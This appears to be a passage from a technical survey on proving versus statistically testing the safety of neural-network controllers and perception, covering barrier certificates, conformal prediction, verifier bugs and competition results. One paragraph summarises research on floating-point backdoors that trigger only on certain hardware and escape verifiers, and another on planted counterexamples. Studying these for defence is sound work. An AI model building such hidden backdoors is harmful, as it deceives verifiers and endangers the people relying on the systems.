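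A trajectory that meets the certificate's conditions also has the property, so the certificate's ε also bounds the failure rate. But the direct test gives a tighter bound in every row, usually thousands of times faster. Rickard and colleagues find that the gap on the benchmark becomes marginal with enough trajectories, but an engineer who only wants a failure rate still has no reason to train a certificate.

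The certificate gives an engineer a function whose zero level is a boundary in the state space between the starting states and the unsafe ones. A count of failures can't provide this boundary. If someone later writes a model of the system, a verifier can also check the function as a candidate certificate.

Rickard and colleagues mainly see it as a step towards designing controllers. Wang and colleagues describe one way to use a certificate for this, called a safety filter. The filter evaluates the certificate while the system runs and overrides the ordinary controller only when its action would make the state unsafe. If the certificate is statistical, ε no longer applies once the filter starts to override the controller, because the closed loop is no longer the one that produced the sampled trajectories. The engineer would have to sample new trajectories with the filter switched on.

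### Removing ε with a Lipschitz constant

Rickard and colleagues compare their method with one that Nejati, Lavaei, Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani published in 2023. The 2023 method aims for the stronger conclusion that, with confidence 1−β, every trajectory from the starting set is safe. Each of its samples is a single transition from a random state, drawn from anywhere in the state space, to the next state.

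The method looks for a certificate that meets its conditions with as much room to spare as possible. Let μ be the largest violation at any sample, so that a negative μ means that all the samples have a margin. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the violation. If every state lies within a distance r of some sample, the conditions hold everywhere as long as

μ + L·r ≤ 0

With samples on a grid, r follows from the spacing. Random samples can leave gaps, so r has to be derived from ε instead. By sampling theory, with confidence 1−β, the states whose violation exceeds μ have a total probability of at most ε. If the violation exceeded μ + L·r at some state, it would exceed μ throughout the ball of radius r around that state. This is impossible if every such ball has a probability greater than ε, so under that condition the violation never exceeds μ + L·r, with the same confidence.

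The price is that ε has to be smaller than the probability of a small ball. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Safe Controller Synthesis for Deterministic Systems*, give a formula for that probability when the samples are uniform over a box with n dimensions:

π^(n/2)·r^n / (2^n·Γ(n/2 + 1)·volume of the box)

For even n, Γ(n/2 + 1) is the factorial of n/2. The factor 2^n covers the worst case, where the ball is centred on a corner of the box and only 1/2^n of its volume lies inside.

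In a box with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.1 has a probability of at least 0.0079 in two dimensions, 0.000031 in four and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in eight. The number of samples required is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Going from two dimensions to four therefore requires about 250 times as many samples, and going from two to eight about 50 million times as many, even if the certificate has no more coefficients.

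Chen and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by testing the fitted certificate on fresh transitions. They combine the number of violations in this test with the number of original samples that determine the certificate, which gives a smaller ε from the same amount of data. They report needing far fewer samples for a room-temperature controller. But ε still has to be smaller than the probability of a ball, so the number of samples still grows exponentially with dimension.

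Rickard and colleagues ran the method of Nejati and colleagues on a DC motor with two state variables, using the Lipschitz constants that Nejati and colleagues provide. The method needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that every trajectory is safe. Rickard and colleagues' own method needed 1,000 trajectories and 0.9 seconds to bound the risk of an unsafe trajectory at 1 per cent, with the same confidence.

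These sample counts aren't directly comparable, because each trajectory contains many transitions. If the motor's trajectories were 100 steps long, like the benchmark's, they contained 100,000 transitions, and the Lipschitz method used less than three times as much data. It also removed the 1 per cent risk entirely, so the extra data seems worthwhile for anyone who trusts the Lipschitz constants.

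Rickard and colleagues calculate that, with four state variables, even 10¹⁹ samples would give the Lipschitz method a guaranteed confidence of only 10⁻³⁰. For a compression set of two, their own method gives ε = 0.02039 from 1,000 trajectories with β = 10⁻⁵.

### Sampling states instead of trajectories

Nejati and colleagues can sample single transitions because their conclusion allows no violations, and if no state violates a condition, no trajectory does either. For a method that tolerates some violations, it matters a great deal whether the tolerance applies to states or to trajectories.

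In Rickard and colleagues' theorem, ε is the probability that a trajectory of 100 steps violates the conditions at least once. Bounding ε at 1 per cent is a much stronger claim than bounding the violation rate among states at 1 per cent. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of a violation, a trajectory would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Reducing this to 1 per cent would require a rate per step of about 0.01 per cent, which takes about 100 times as many samples to establish as a rate of 1 per cent.

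Even this calculation overstates the guarantee from testing random states, because the steps of a trajectory are not independent. The violations might all occur on a few trajectories, or every trajectory might pass through the small region where the violations occur.

Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, construct a system that does the latter. Its state x lies between 0 and 1. While x is above a threshold λ, it halves at every step. Once x is at or below λ, it jumps to x/2 + 1/2, and the halving starts again.

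Let λ be 0.001, and suppose the jump is a violation. A state drawn uniformly at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of jumping at the next step, so a test on 1,000 random states has a 37 per cent chance of finding no jumps. A tester who found none could correctly report, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.3 per cent of states violate the condition, even though every trajectory violates it within 11 steps, because ten halvings bring even x = 1 below the threshold.

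The tester's distribution describes only the first state. After one step, the states follow a different distribution, so a bound for the step from x(0) to x(1) doesn't cover the step from x(1) to x(2). Taking more transitions from the same trajectories doesn't solve this, because those transitions aren't independent samples. Bounds on trajectories also don't extend to longer horizons. In this system, a bound from one-step trajectories is useless for 11 steps, and in general a bound for 100 steps gives no assurance about the 101st.

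Coppola and colleagues therefore also sample whole trajectories, but they build a finite model instead of a certificate. They divide the state space into labelled regions, record which short sequences of labels occur, and connect the sequences that overlap. The risk bound again comes from a small subset of the data, here the fewest trajectories that together contain every recorded sequence. This bound limits the probability that a new trajectory of the same length contains a sequence missing from the model.

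*Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (Binny, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses a handful of demonstrations to teach a robot arm to draw shapes without hitting obstacles. It trains one network to produce the motion, one as a Lyapunov function for reaching the end point, and one as a barrier certificate for avoiding the obstacles. During training, it validates the certificates by checking random states for violations, and adds any it finds to the data.

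When this search finds nothing more, they apply conformal prediction. They draw new random states from the workspace, score each by its worst violation of any condition, and accept the certificates if the threshold score is zero or less. They set both the probability and the confidence to at least 99 per cent.

If the states are sampled uniformly from the workspace, passing this test shows with 99 per cent confidence that the conditions hold on at least 99 per cent of it. By the binomial bound, 459 random states without a violation would be enough. Yet Binny and colleagues write that safe navigation is "formally guaranteed" as long as the robot is in the region that the barrier certificate marks as safe.

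That doesn't follow, even for the learned motion. Their two-dimensional workspace is a square with sides of length 2, so 1 per cent of it has an area of 0.04. A strip 0.01 wide and 4 long has that area, and it could run all the way around a disc of radius 0.6. The barrier condition matters near the boundary of the safe region. It could therefore fail along the whole boundary of a region of that size, leaving trajectories free to cross anywhere, and the certificates could still pass the test. A smooth network is unlikely to fail in exactly this pattern, and the learned paths in their experiments did avoid the obstacles. But the validation doesn't exclude it. (In their discussion, Binny and colleagues describe the stability guarantee as only statistical, which is closer to what they established.)

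Binny and colleagues could get a real guarantee for trajectories with little effort, because the motion comes from a network whose weights they know. They could simulate it from random starting states and count the trajectories that hit an obstacle or miss the end point, which would bound the failure rate per trajectory without using the certificates. They could also try to prove the certificate conditions. They reject SMT solvers because they don't scale to deep networks, and Lipschitz arguments because they are too conservative. But with only two or three state variables, the kind of bound propagation that Vertovec and colleagues used might well verify the certificates at every state outside a small region around the end point.

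## What each guarantee assumes, and what happens when an assumption fails

A verifier might well prove that the motion from Binny and colleagues' networks never touches an obstacle. But a real arm also has joints that flex, motors that lag and sensors that misjudge distances, and the proof covers these only if the equations include them. A test on the real arm includes all of them, but its bound holds only if later tasks resemble the test cases. Much of the disagreement between supporters of proof and supporters of testing is about whether it is easier to defend the assumption that the model matches the machine or the assumption that the test cases match the cases in use.

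### Allowing for errors in the model

Like Wei and colleagues' Lyapunov functions, a barrier certificate can allow for model errors up to a known size. Suppose the real system follows

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + e(k)

where f is the model and e(k) is an unknown error of length s or less. The original step condition, that B never rises, is now too strict, because at the state where B is lowest any error raises it. For safety, it is enough that trajectories can't leave the region where B ≤ 0:

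B(f(x) + e) ≤ 0 for every x with B(x) ≤ 0 and every e of length at most s

If B changes by at most L per unit of distance in that region, this holds whenever

B(f(x)) ≤ −L·s

In other words, the state that the model predicts must lie inside the boundary by a margin, and the margin grows with the error.

For the benchmark system and its barrier certificate B = x1² − x1·x2 + x2² − 1, L is about 2.45. If B is at most 0, one step of the model brings it to at most −0.0475. The proof therefore holds for any error up to 0.0475/2.45, or about 0.019, per step. That is a large tolerance, since the system moves only 0.05 in a step from (1, 0).

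Larger errors can make the system unsafe. If the real system adds (0.03, −0.03) at every step, an error of length 0.042, its equilibrium moves from the origin to (1.2, 0.6), on the edge of the unsafe set. A trajectory that starts at the origin then enters the unsafe set at step 36. For errors between 0.019 and 0.042, this certificate doesn't show whether the system is safe, though another one might.

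Justifying the value of s is the hard part. Samari and colleagues write that the mismatch between a fitted model and the true system remains difficult to quantify, and that well-established fitting methods exist mainly for linear systems.

If the model's error stays below s at every step of 299 random recorded flights, then with 95 per cent confidence the error will exceed s in at most 1 per cent of new flights. The proof then implies, with the same confidence, that at most 1 per cent of new flights will be unsafe. But if the 299 recorded flights were also safe, the binomial bound gives this result without a model. To rule out unsafe flights altogether, the engineer needs a limit on the error that holds at every state, which takes a physical argument or a Lipschitz constant for the error.

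### Cameras and laser scanners

Nobody has an equation for the image that a camera will deliver in a given state. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, therefore don't model the camera. A perception network reduces each image to the few numbers that the controller needs, such as the car's position. They treat each of these numbers as the true value plus an error, bound the error from data, and prove the rest:

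1. Run the closed loop many times in simulation and record the perception error at each step. Divide the state space into regions, because a camera may work well in one place and badly in another. In each region, score every trajectory by its largest error there, and use conformal prediction to set an error limit.
2. Calculate sets that contain every state the system can reach from any starting state, as long as the error stays within the limit for the region the system is in.

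Images from the same trajectory aren't independent, so each trajectory contributes only one score per region. Each region has its own limit and a permitted probability that a new trajectory exceeds it. These probabilities add up to 5 per cent, so the probability that a new trajectory exceeds at least one limit is at most 5 per cent. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best solutions, chooses the regions so that the limits are tight where the system spends most of its time.

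They tried this on two systems. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to roll up one hill to gain enough speed for the other. Its neural controller already had a proof for exact measurements of position and speed, but now a network estimates the position from blurred images. The other system is a model racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. For each system they simulated 4,000 trajectories and kept 2,000 of them for testing. For comparison, they also used an earlier method that sets a separate error limit for each time step. These are the results with the smallest reachable sets:

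| Error limits set by | Mountain Car: total width of sets | Test runs within limits | Racing car: total area of sets | Closest to a wall | Test runs within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region of the state space | 4.36 | 95.2% | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 97.5% |
| Time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 94.6% |

The regions clearly help with Mountain Car, where the sets are a fifth narrower, but on the racing car the difference in area is half a per cent.

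For the racing car, the combined result is that a new run stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls for 50 steps with probability at least 95 per cent. Step 2 adds no uncertainty, because its calculation covers every error within the limits. Geng and colleagues call the 95 per cent a confidence level, but it corresponds to a risk bound ε of 0.05. As usual with conformal prediction, the 95 per cent is an average over calibration sets. To be 95 per cent confident in the limits they actually use for Mountain Car, with seven regions and 1,500 calibration runs, they would have to take roughly the fourth largest score in each region instead of the tenth, assuming every run passes through every region.

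A plain test would give a smaller ε here too. If the racing car kept its distance from the walls in all 1,000 calibration runs, the binomial bound on the probability of a closer approach would be 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The combination adds a proof that covers every starting state. Even if the car always starts from the worst spot in the starting area, it stays within the calculated sets as long as the perception errors stay within their limits.

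The result depends on both kinds of assumption. The equations for the racing car assume that its tyres never slip, and the error limits hold only for the conditions in the calibration data. Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a distribution shift because the perception network's training images had no blur. But the calibration images had the same blur as the test images, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when fog first appears after deployment.

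### When the verifier is wrong

Even when the model is perfect, a proof can be wrong if the program that checked it is faulty. In the 2023 edition of the annual competition for neural network verifiers, the verifier Marabou reported success on every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no competing tool could find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) reports that the result was unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

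Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult instance. The competition compares the tools' answers, which doesn't help when only one tool has an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still reports instances of the same vision benchmark on which only one tool reached a verdict, in about one second.

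Zhou, Shen and colleagues therefore built instances known to be unsafe, so a verifier that declares any of them safe has a bug. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly, then kept only the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks couldn't find.

Three of the four verifiers tested made false claims. α,β-CROWN, which is also used to check learned controllers, wrongly verified all nine instances in one mode and six of the nine in another. Those instances used a network with an average-pooling layer, which averages neighbouring values in an image. NeuralSAT made false claims about the same kind of network, and the 2023 version of Marabou made them on 29 of 30 instances with other network designs.

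The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library they share. It assumed that the windows of a pooling layer never overlap, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. The library's developers have fixed the bug. So two verifiers may agree only because they use the same code. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers again suspect the connection to an external solver.

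No tool made a false claim about the networks with only fully connected layers, the type that most controllers and certificates use. This is reassuring, but the benchmark tests image-style classification, not certificate conditions. Since then, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) has added instances of this kind to the competition. Some verifiers also produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does for Cao and colleagues' certificates. Zhou, Shen and colleagues note that this works only for specific verifiers.

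Rounding errors can also invalidate a guarantee. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradict a verifier's claims because the verifier neglected rounding errors. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly proves something about the network as an exact mathematical function, whereas the network in use runs on hardware that rounds. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 if the computer adds the 1 first and 1 if it subtracts first. An attacker can build such a sum into a network to detect which hardware it is running on, and make it misbehave only on particular hardware. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed these backdoors.

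An engineer who can bound the rounding error in an honestly built controller can treat the error as one more disturbance and add it to the margin. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound. Checking the code that runs would be more direct, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that general software verifiers don't scale well to large networks. A random test has the advantage here because it runs the real code, as long as the test machine rounds the same way as the machine in use.

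### When conditions in use differ from the test

Testing has a similar weakness. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes statistical methods as brittle when the distribution of inputs changes.

How much a change can matter depends on how one measures it. The total variation distance τ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Failure is an event, so if the system fails with probability at most ε on test cases, then

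failure probability in use ≤ ε + τ

With ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.05, the bound rises to 0.051, and the actual failure rate can come close to that. If 5 per cent of the cases in use are of a new kind on which the system always fails, the failure rate is about 0.05, and the 3,000 or so runs without a failure behind the original bound would not have revealed it. More runs wouldn't help, because they reduce ε but not τ.

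The bound is much better when the test included every kind of case and only the proportions have changed. If no case is more than M times as likely in use as in the test, then

failure probability in use ≤ M·ε

Suppose snow makes up 2 per cent of the test cases and 10 per cent of the cases in use, and nothing else changes. Then M = 5, and the bound is 0.005. The total variation distance is 0.08, which would give a weaker bound of 0.081. A tester can also prepare for such a change by doing more runs. To guarantee a bound of 0.001 in use with M = 5, the tester has to establish a bound of 0.0002 in the test, which takes about 15,000 clean runs instead of 3,000. If the test contains no snow, no finite M exists.

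Weather records can supply the share of snowy days, but the distance between two distributions of camera images is much harder to estimate, so any value of τ or M for a system with a camera is partly a judgement. A proof needs neither number for the starting states it covers, although a proof about random disturbances still needs the right noise distribution.

### How a new controller changes the data

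Changing the controller shifts the distribution even if the weather, the road and the starting states stay the same, because the controller's actions determine which states the system visits.

The earlier noisy system, x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k), has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the long run, its state has a standard deviation of about 0.115 and is more than 0.4 away from zero only 0.05 per cent of the time. If a gentler controller changes the factor 0.5 to 0.9, the state's standard deviation doubles to about 0.23, and the state is beyond 0.4 about 8 per cent of the time, roughly 150 times as often. If a sensor works badly beyond 0.4, tests with the old controller would hardly have shown it.

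For this reason, Geng and colleagues collect all their trajectories with the controller they want to verify. If an engineer later retunes it, they need new trajectories to recompute the error limits, even though the camera and perception network are the same. For a known system, the engineer would have to check the certificate again but wouldn't need new data.

### Dependent runs and reused test cases

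The binomial bound also fails if the runs aren't independent. Suppose a car fails on icy days, which make up 5 per cent of all days, and a tester does 1,000 runs spread over ten randomly chosen days. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of those days is icy, in which case the tester reports a failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, although the true rate is 5 per cent. If each day is counted as one sample instead, ten days without a failure give an upper bound of only 26 per cent at the same confidence.

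Reusing a test set is a more tempting mistake, because fresh cases are expensive. Suppose a developer tests a pedestrian detector on 2,995 cases and it misses three. The developer retrains it on those three, and the new version passes all 2,995. With fresh cases, that result would have bounded the miss rate at 0.001. The bound doesn't apply here, because the new version was trained on three of the test cases and could have passed them by memorising them.

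If the new version depends on the test set only through those three cases, they form a compression set, and the other 2,992 still count as evidence. The cautious compression-set formula given earlier then yields a bound of about 0.011 at 95 per cent confidence, eleven times the planned bound.

Reusing a test set weakens the guarantee less when the developer gets less feedback from it. If the developer learns only whether each version passed, and stops at the first success, the usual correction for repeated attempts (dividing β among them) is enough. For up to 20 versions, the test set needs 5,989 cases instead of 2,995. This holds even if the developer revises the system in response to each failure, because the only possible history before the first pass is a series of failures.

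### Attackers

Nessler and colleagues' warning that random tests are weak evidence of resistance to attacks is easy to put into numbers. If a share q of the cases in use come from someone who can always find a failure, the failure rate can reach

(1 − q)·ε + q

With ε = 0.001 and attacks in 1 per cent of cases, that is about 0.011, nearly all of it due to the attacks.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find. In the two models they examined, the counterexamples lay, on average, less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly. An attack with 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps from each did not find them. A random test would almost certainly miss them too, but whoever planted one can use it at any time.

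A proof protects against an attacker much better than a statistical guarantee does, because it covers every case in the verified region, including those an attacker would choose. The attacker's best option is then to find an input outside the region. Verifiers of image networks usually consider small changes to each pixel, but *Science of Safe AI* points out that in practice the changes come from rain, fog or someone altering the scene. A sticker on a road sign, for example, changes a few pixels by a lot, so the proof doesn't cover it. If a controller's input is a handful of physical quantities, the region can include every value they can take, and the attacker can then target only the sensors.

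### Bensalem and colleagues' two-step proposal

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude from difficulties like these that existing work doesn't achieve provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned components. They criticise both verification and testing. Verifiers can't handle an environment as open as a city street, and the bounding methods they review handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in real systems have millions. Testers often choose inputs to activate as many neurons as possible, but activating more neurons correlates only weakly with finding defects. Other testers look for realistic failures, which helps developers repair the network but doesn't put an upper bound on how many failures remain.

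They also reject the assumption, which engineers sometimes make about conventional software, that a program may contain no faults, because failures of neural networks are so easy to find.

This argument does not hold for every learned component. Verifiers have proved properties of many neural controllers for systems with known dynamics. The argument is much more convincing for perception, where nobody can write down the requirement or a model of the environment.

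One proposal aims for a statistical guarantee in two steps. The first is to analyze the whole system, with its requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the car always stops before it reaches a pedestrian". Each term that depends on perception has its own error bound and confidence, and engineers work out what these imply for the system. If perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere, an average error rate for the perception network is enough. Otherwise, they need a bound for the particular input.

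The second step establishes those bounds for the learned component. Since they don't expect any network to be safe enough alone, they pair it with a run-time monitor, a program that checks each input while the system operates. The monitor uses recorded data:

1. Group the recorded inputs, or the features that the network extracts from them, into clusters of similar cases.
2. Draw a box around each cluster, and mark it as good or bad depending on whether the network was right there.
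3. In use, accept the network's answer if the new input falls in a good box, and reject it if the input falls in a bad one.

Bensalem and colleagues want one bound on the error within each box and another on how often new inputs fall within any box. They leave combining the two bounds to future work.

Suppose the monitor has 100 good boxes, and the engineer wants an error rate of at most 1 per cent in each, with 95 per cent confidence in all the bounds together. Each box then needs 757 fresh inputs without an error, or 75,700 in total. The inputs have to be fresh because the boxes were drawn to fit the old ones. The error rate among accepted inputs is then at most 1 per cent, however often each box occurs. A binomial test of all accepted inputs together would need only 299, but its bound could fail if the mix of boxes changed. Testing each box separately takes far more data but protects against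 that kind of distribution shift, though not against a change in the inputs within a box.

A monitored system also needs a fallback for when the monitor rejects an answer, and Bensalem and colleagues suggest, for example, switching to a simpler controller. They point out that a monitor that rejects everything makes the network perfectly safe but useless. A monitor in use rarely has the right answer to compare against, so it can only check whether an input resembles earlier ones. It may match a pedestrian in an unusual costume to a familiar piece of street furniture.

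Later work by Geng and colleagues makes one version of the link between component and system by deriving a bound for the whole closed loop from statistical limits on perception errors. It doesn't need to settle whether failures are related, because the calculation allows the errors within a trajectory to take any values up to their limits, in any combination. But it covers two simulated systems with known equations, a fixed controller and a limited number of steps, so it doesn't answer the objection about open environments. *Science of Safe AI* still describes combining statistical guarantees as difficult in larger systems that mix learned components with conventional software.

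## What each guarantee costs in computation and data

Even when every assumption holds, a guarantee may require more computation or data than an engineer can obtain. A verifier can run for days without returning an answer, and a test may need more hours of operation than a whole fleet will ever log. Critics use sound mathematics to argue against both proof and testing, but it is less conclusive than they suggest. Critics of proof cite a theorem about how hard neural networks are to verify, and critics of testing cite calculations of how much testing rare failures require.

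### Why verification is hard in the worst case

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks of ReLU neurons is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds counterexamples quickly in every case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

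Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, point out that the proof pairs each solution of a logical formula with one counterexample. A simplified version starts from a formula made of clauses such as (A or B or not C), and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. This problem is NP-complete. Now build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, whose output is the sum of

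- |2x − 1| for each input x, which is 1 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and smaller in between
- 1 − relu(1 − a − b − c) for each clause, where a, b and c are the clause's inputs, with x replaced by 1 − x after a "not". This is 1 if a + b + c is at least 1, and smaller otherwise.

With n variables and m clauses, the output reaches n + m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Proving that the output always stays below n + m therefore proves that the formula has no solution. The network has only one hidden layer, so a verifier that was fast on every network of that depth would also quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution.

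### What the theorem leaves open

The NP-completeness theorem does not set a size above which verifying a network becomes intractable, although Levy and Perl write that NP-completeness makes it intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, such as those that encode logic puzzles, and these have little in common with a network trained to steer smoothly.

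The number of on/off combinations that can occur in a relu network depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons. Suppose a network has two inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 relu neurons. Each neuron switches between off and on at a straight line in the plane, and 128 lines cut a plane into at most 8,257 pieces. Only one combination occurs in each piece, so at most 8,257 can occur. With 12 inputs, the limit rises to about 2.6 × 10¹⁶. A solver that treats the neurons as 128 independent choices faces about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations in either case.

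Ordinary software is, in theory, even harder to verify than neural networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) notes that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, even with unlimited time. Yet aircraft makers use the analyser Astrée to rule out run-time errors in programs of a few million lines, with very few false alarms. This is possible because Astrée sometimes fails to confirm that a correct program is correct. Network verifiers likewise sometimes return "unknown", and their usefulness depends on how often they do so on networks people want to use.

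### Networks on their own

The organisers of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits within a benchmark can add up to at most six hours. Several image benchmarks allow 100 seconds per problem. These are the four tools that settled the most problems on the main track:

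| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

(Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", which means written largely by prompting a language model.)

The percentage of problems solved would be a poor guide to performance on ordinary networks, because many proposers deliberately choose hard problems. For three of the image benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed every problem that a basic form of bound propagation could verify. Another benchmark has 60 problems, 18 of which α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

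Network size is a poor guide to difficulty here too. The largest network described has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Two vision transformers are at the other extreme. The α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Their problems allow each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range, which is far from proving anything about a camera system that a carmaker would install.

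In one benchmark that involves certificates, the task is to check whether a Lyapunov function for a drone flying in a vertical plane meets its condition at every state where the function's value lies between two levels. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small trained network so that the problem contains only ReLU neurons.

### Controllers in a closed loop

Bounding errors build up from step to step in a closed loop, so the networks in this field are much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers this year's competition for neural controllers, in which no controller has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers.

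Four tools tried 12 benchmarks, some with several versions. CORA settled 21 of the 23 versions it attempted, and CROWN-Reach settled 21 of 22. Each total includes seven cases where the tool found a violation, and one of CORA's proofs covers only a reduced set of starting states. The harder benchmarks separate the tools better (times are in seconds):

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
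|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | no result | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | no result |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no result | no result | no result |

CORA did better on the quadrotor in the competition than in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison, where it and every other tool failed. Akinwande and colleagues had converted the equations to discrete steps, and CORA's developers tuned its settings for each competition benchmark. Either difference could explain the better result.

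The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the standard one as the robust one. The robust controller was trained on sets of states instead of single points, to make it less sensitive to small differences in the state. An engineer who can retrain the controller may gain more from this kind of training than from a faster verifier.

Spacecraft docking remains unsolved, although it has only four state variables and simple equations. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other craft. The condition is nonlinear because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares of the state variables. CORA's simulations look stable, but its bounding sets grow uncontrollably. Most tools fail on the cart-pole problem because its controller acts every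 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the bounds can loosen at each of 500 steps.

Progress since 2025 has mostly been in speed. JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes on the double pendulum instead of 40, but the four tools can still settle nearly the same problems as before.

### How splitting grows with dimension

CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor in about an hour by splitting its starting region into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes. If the bounds had still been too loose, halving the width of the boxes in all six uncertain directions would have produced 64 times as many boxes and lengthened the run to two and a half days.

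The exponent is the number of directions a tool has to split, which can be well below the number of state variables. Six of the quadrotor's 12 variables start at exactly zero, and CROWN-Reach split only four of the others. Certificates benefit less from this because their conditions must hold throughout a region that extends in every direction. Vertovec and colleagues' largest run, for example, needed about three million pieces. Methods that fill the state space with samples have the same problem, so the Lipschitz method that needed 257,149 samples for a motor with two state variables was infeasible with four.

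On the quadrotor, JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting region 100 times narrower in each of the six uncertain directions, and that proof took about ten seconds. Covering the full region with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, such proofs, which would take about 300,000 years to run one after another. CORA, which represents sets differently, proved the property for the full region in 33 seconds. An estimate based on one tool's splitting is therefore a poor guide to what proof can achieve, although a better representation may not exist for the next system.

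### Three billion hours without a failure

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing that a system meets this limit with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to complete the failure-free test, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

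In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued from this kind of calculation that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also rejected the alternative of building three separate versions and voting on the output, because the claim that the versions fail independently needs evidence too. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a billion hours. A shared weakness that shows up once in a million hours would make the failure rate 1,000 times higher than claimed, and ruling it out would take three million failure-free hours.

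Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar argument the same year, about how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. If every failure rate seems equally plausible before the test, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 10,000, and a one in 100,000 chance of surviving a billion.

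### Starting from prior evidence

That calculation assumes that the engineers know nothing about the system beforehand, which is rarely true. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹, and think that otherwise it is 10⁻³. A system with the higher rate has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of running for 10,000 hours without a failure. If the system does run that long without one, they can be 99.9995 per cent sure that its rate is at most 10⁻⁹.

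But if the alternative is 10⁻⁶, the same test raises confidence only from 90 to 90.1 per cent, because a system with that failure rate would almost certainly pass too. Testing can rule out high failure rates, but other evidence has to rule out the rates between those and the target. For conventional software, proofs and reviews of the code can provide some of that evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence about the internal workings of a perception network, so the prior for one would be mostly opinion.

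### Simulating billions of runs

Computers can run simulations in parallel and faster than real time. Rickard and colleagues tested their two-variable benchmark directly on 1,000 trajectories in about six seconds. At that rate, three billion trajectories would take seven months on the same computer, or about five hours on 1,000 such computers. If none of them failed, the test would bound the risk of failure at 10⁻⁹ per trajectory with 95 per cent confidence.

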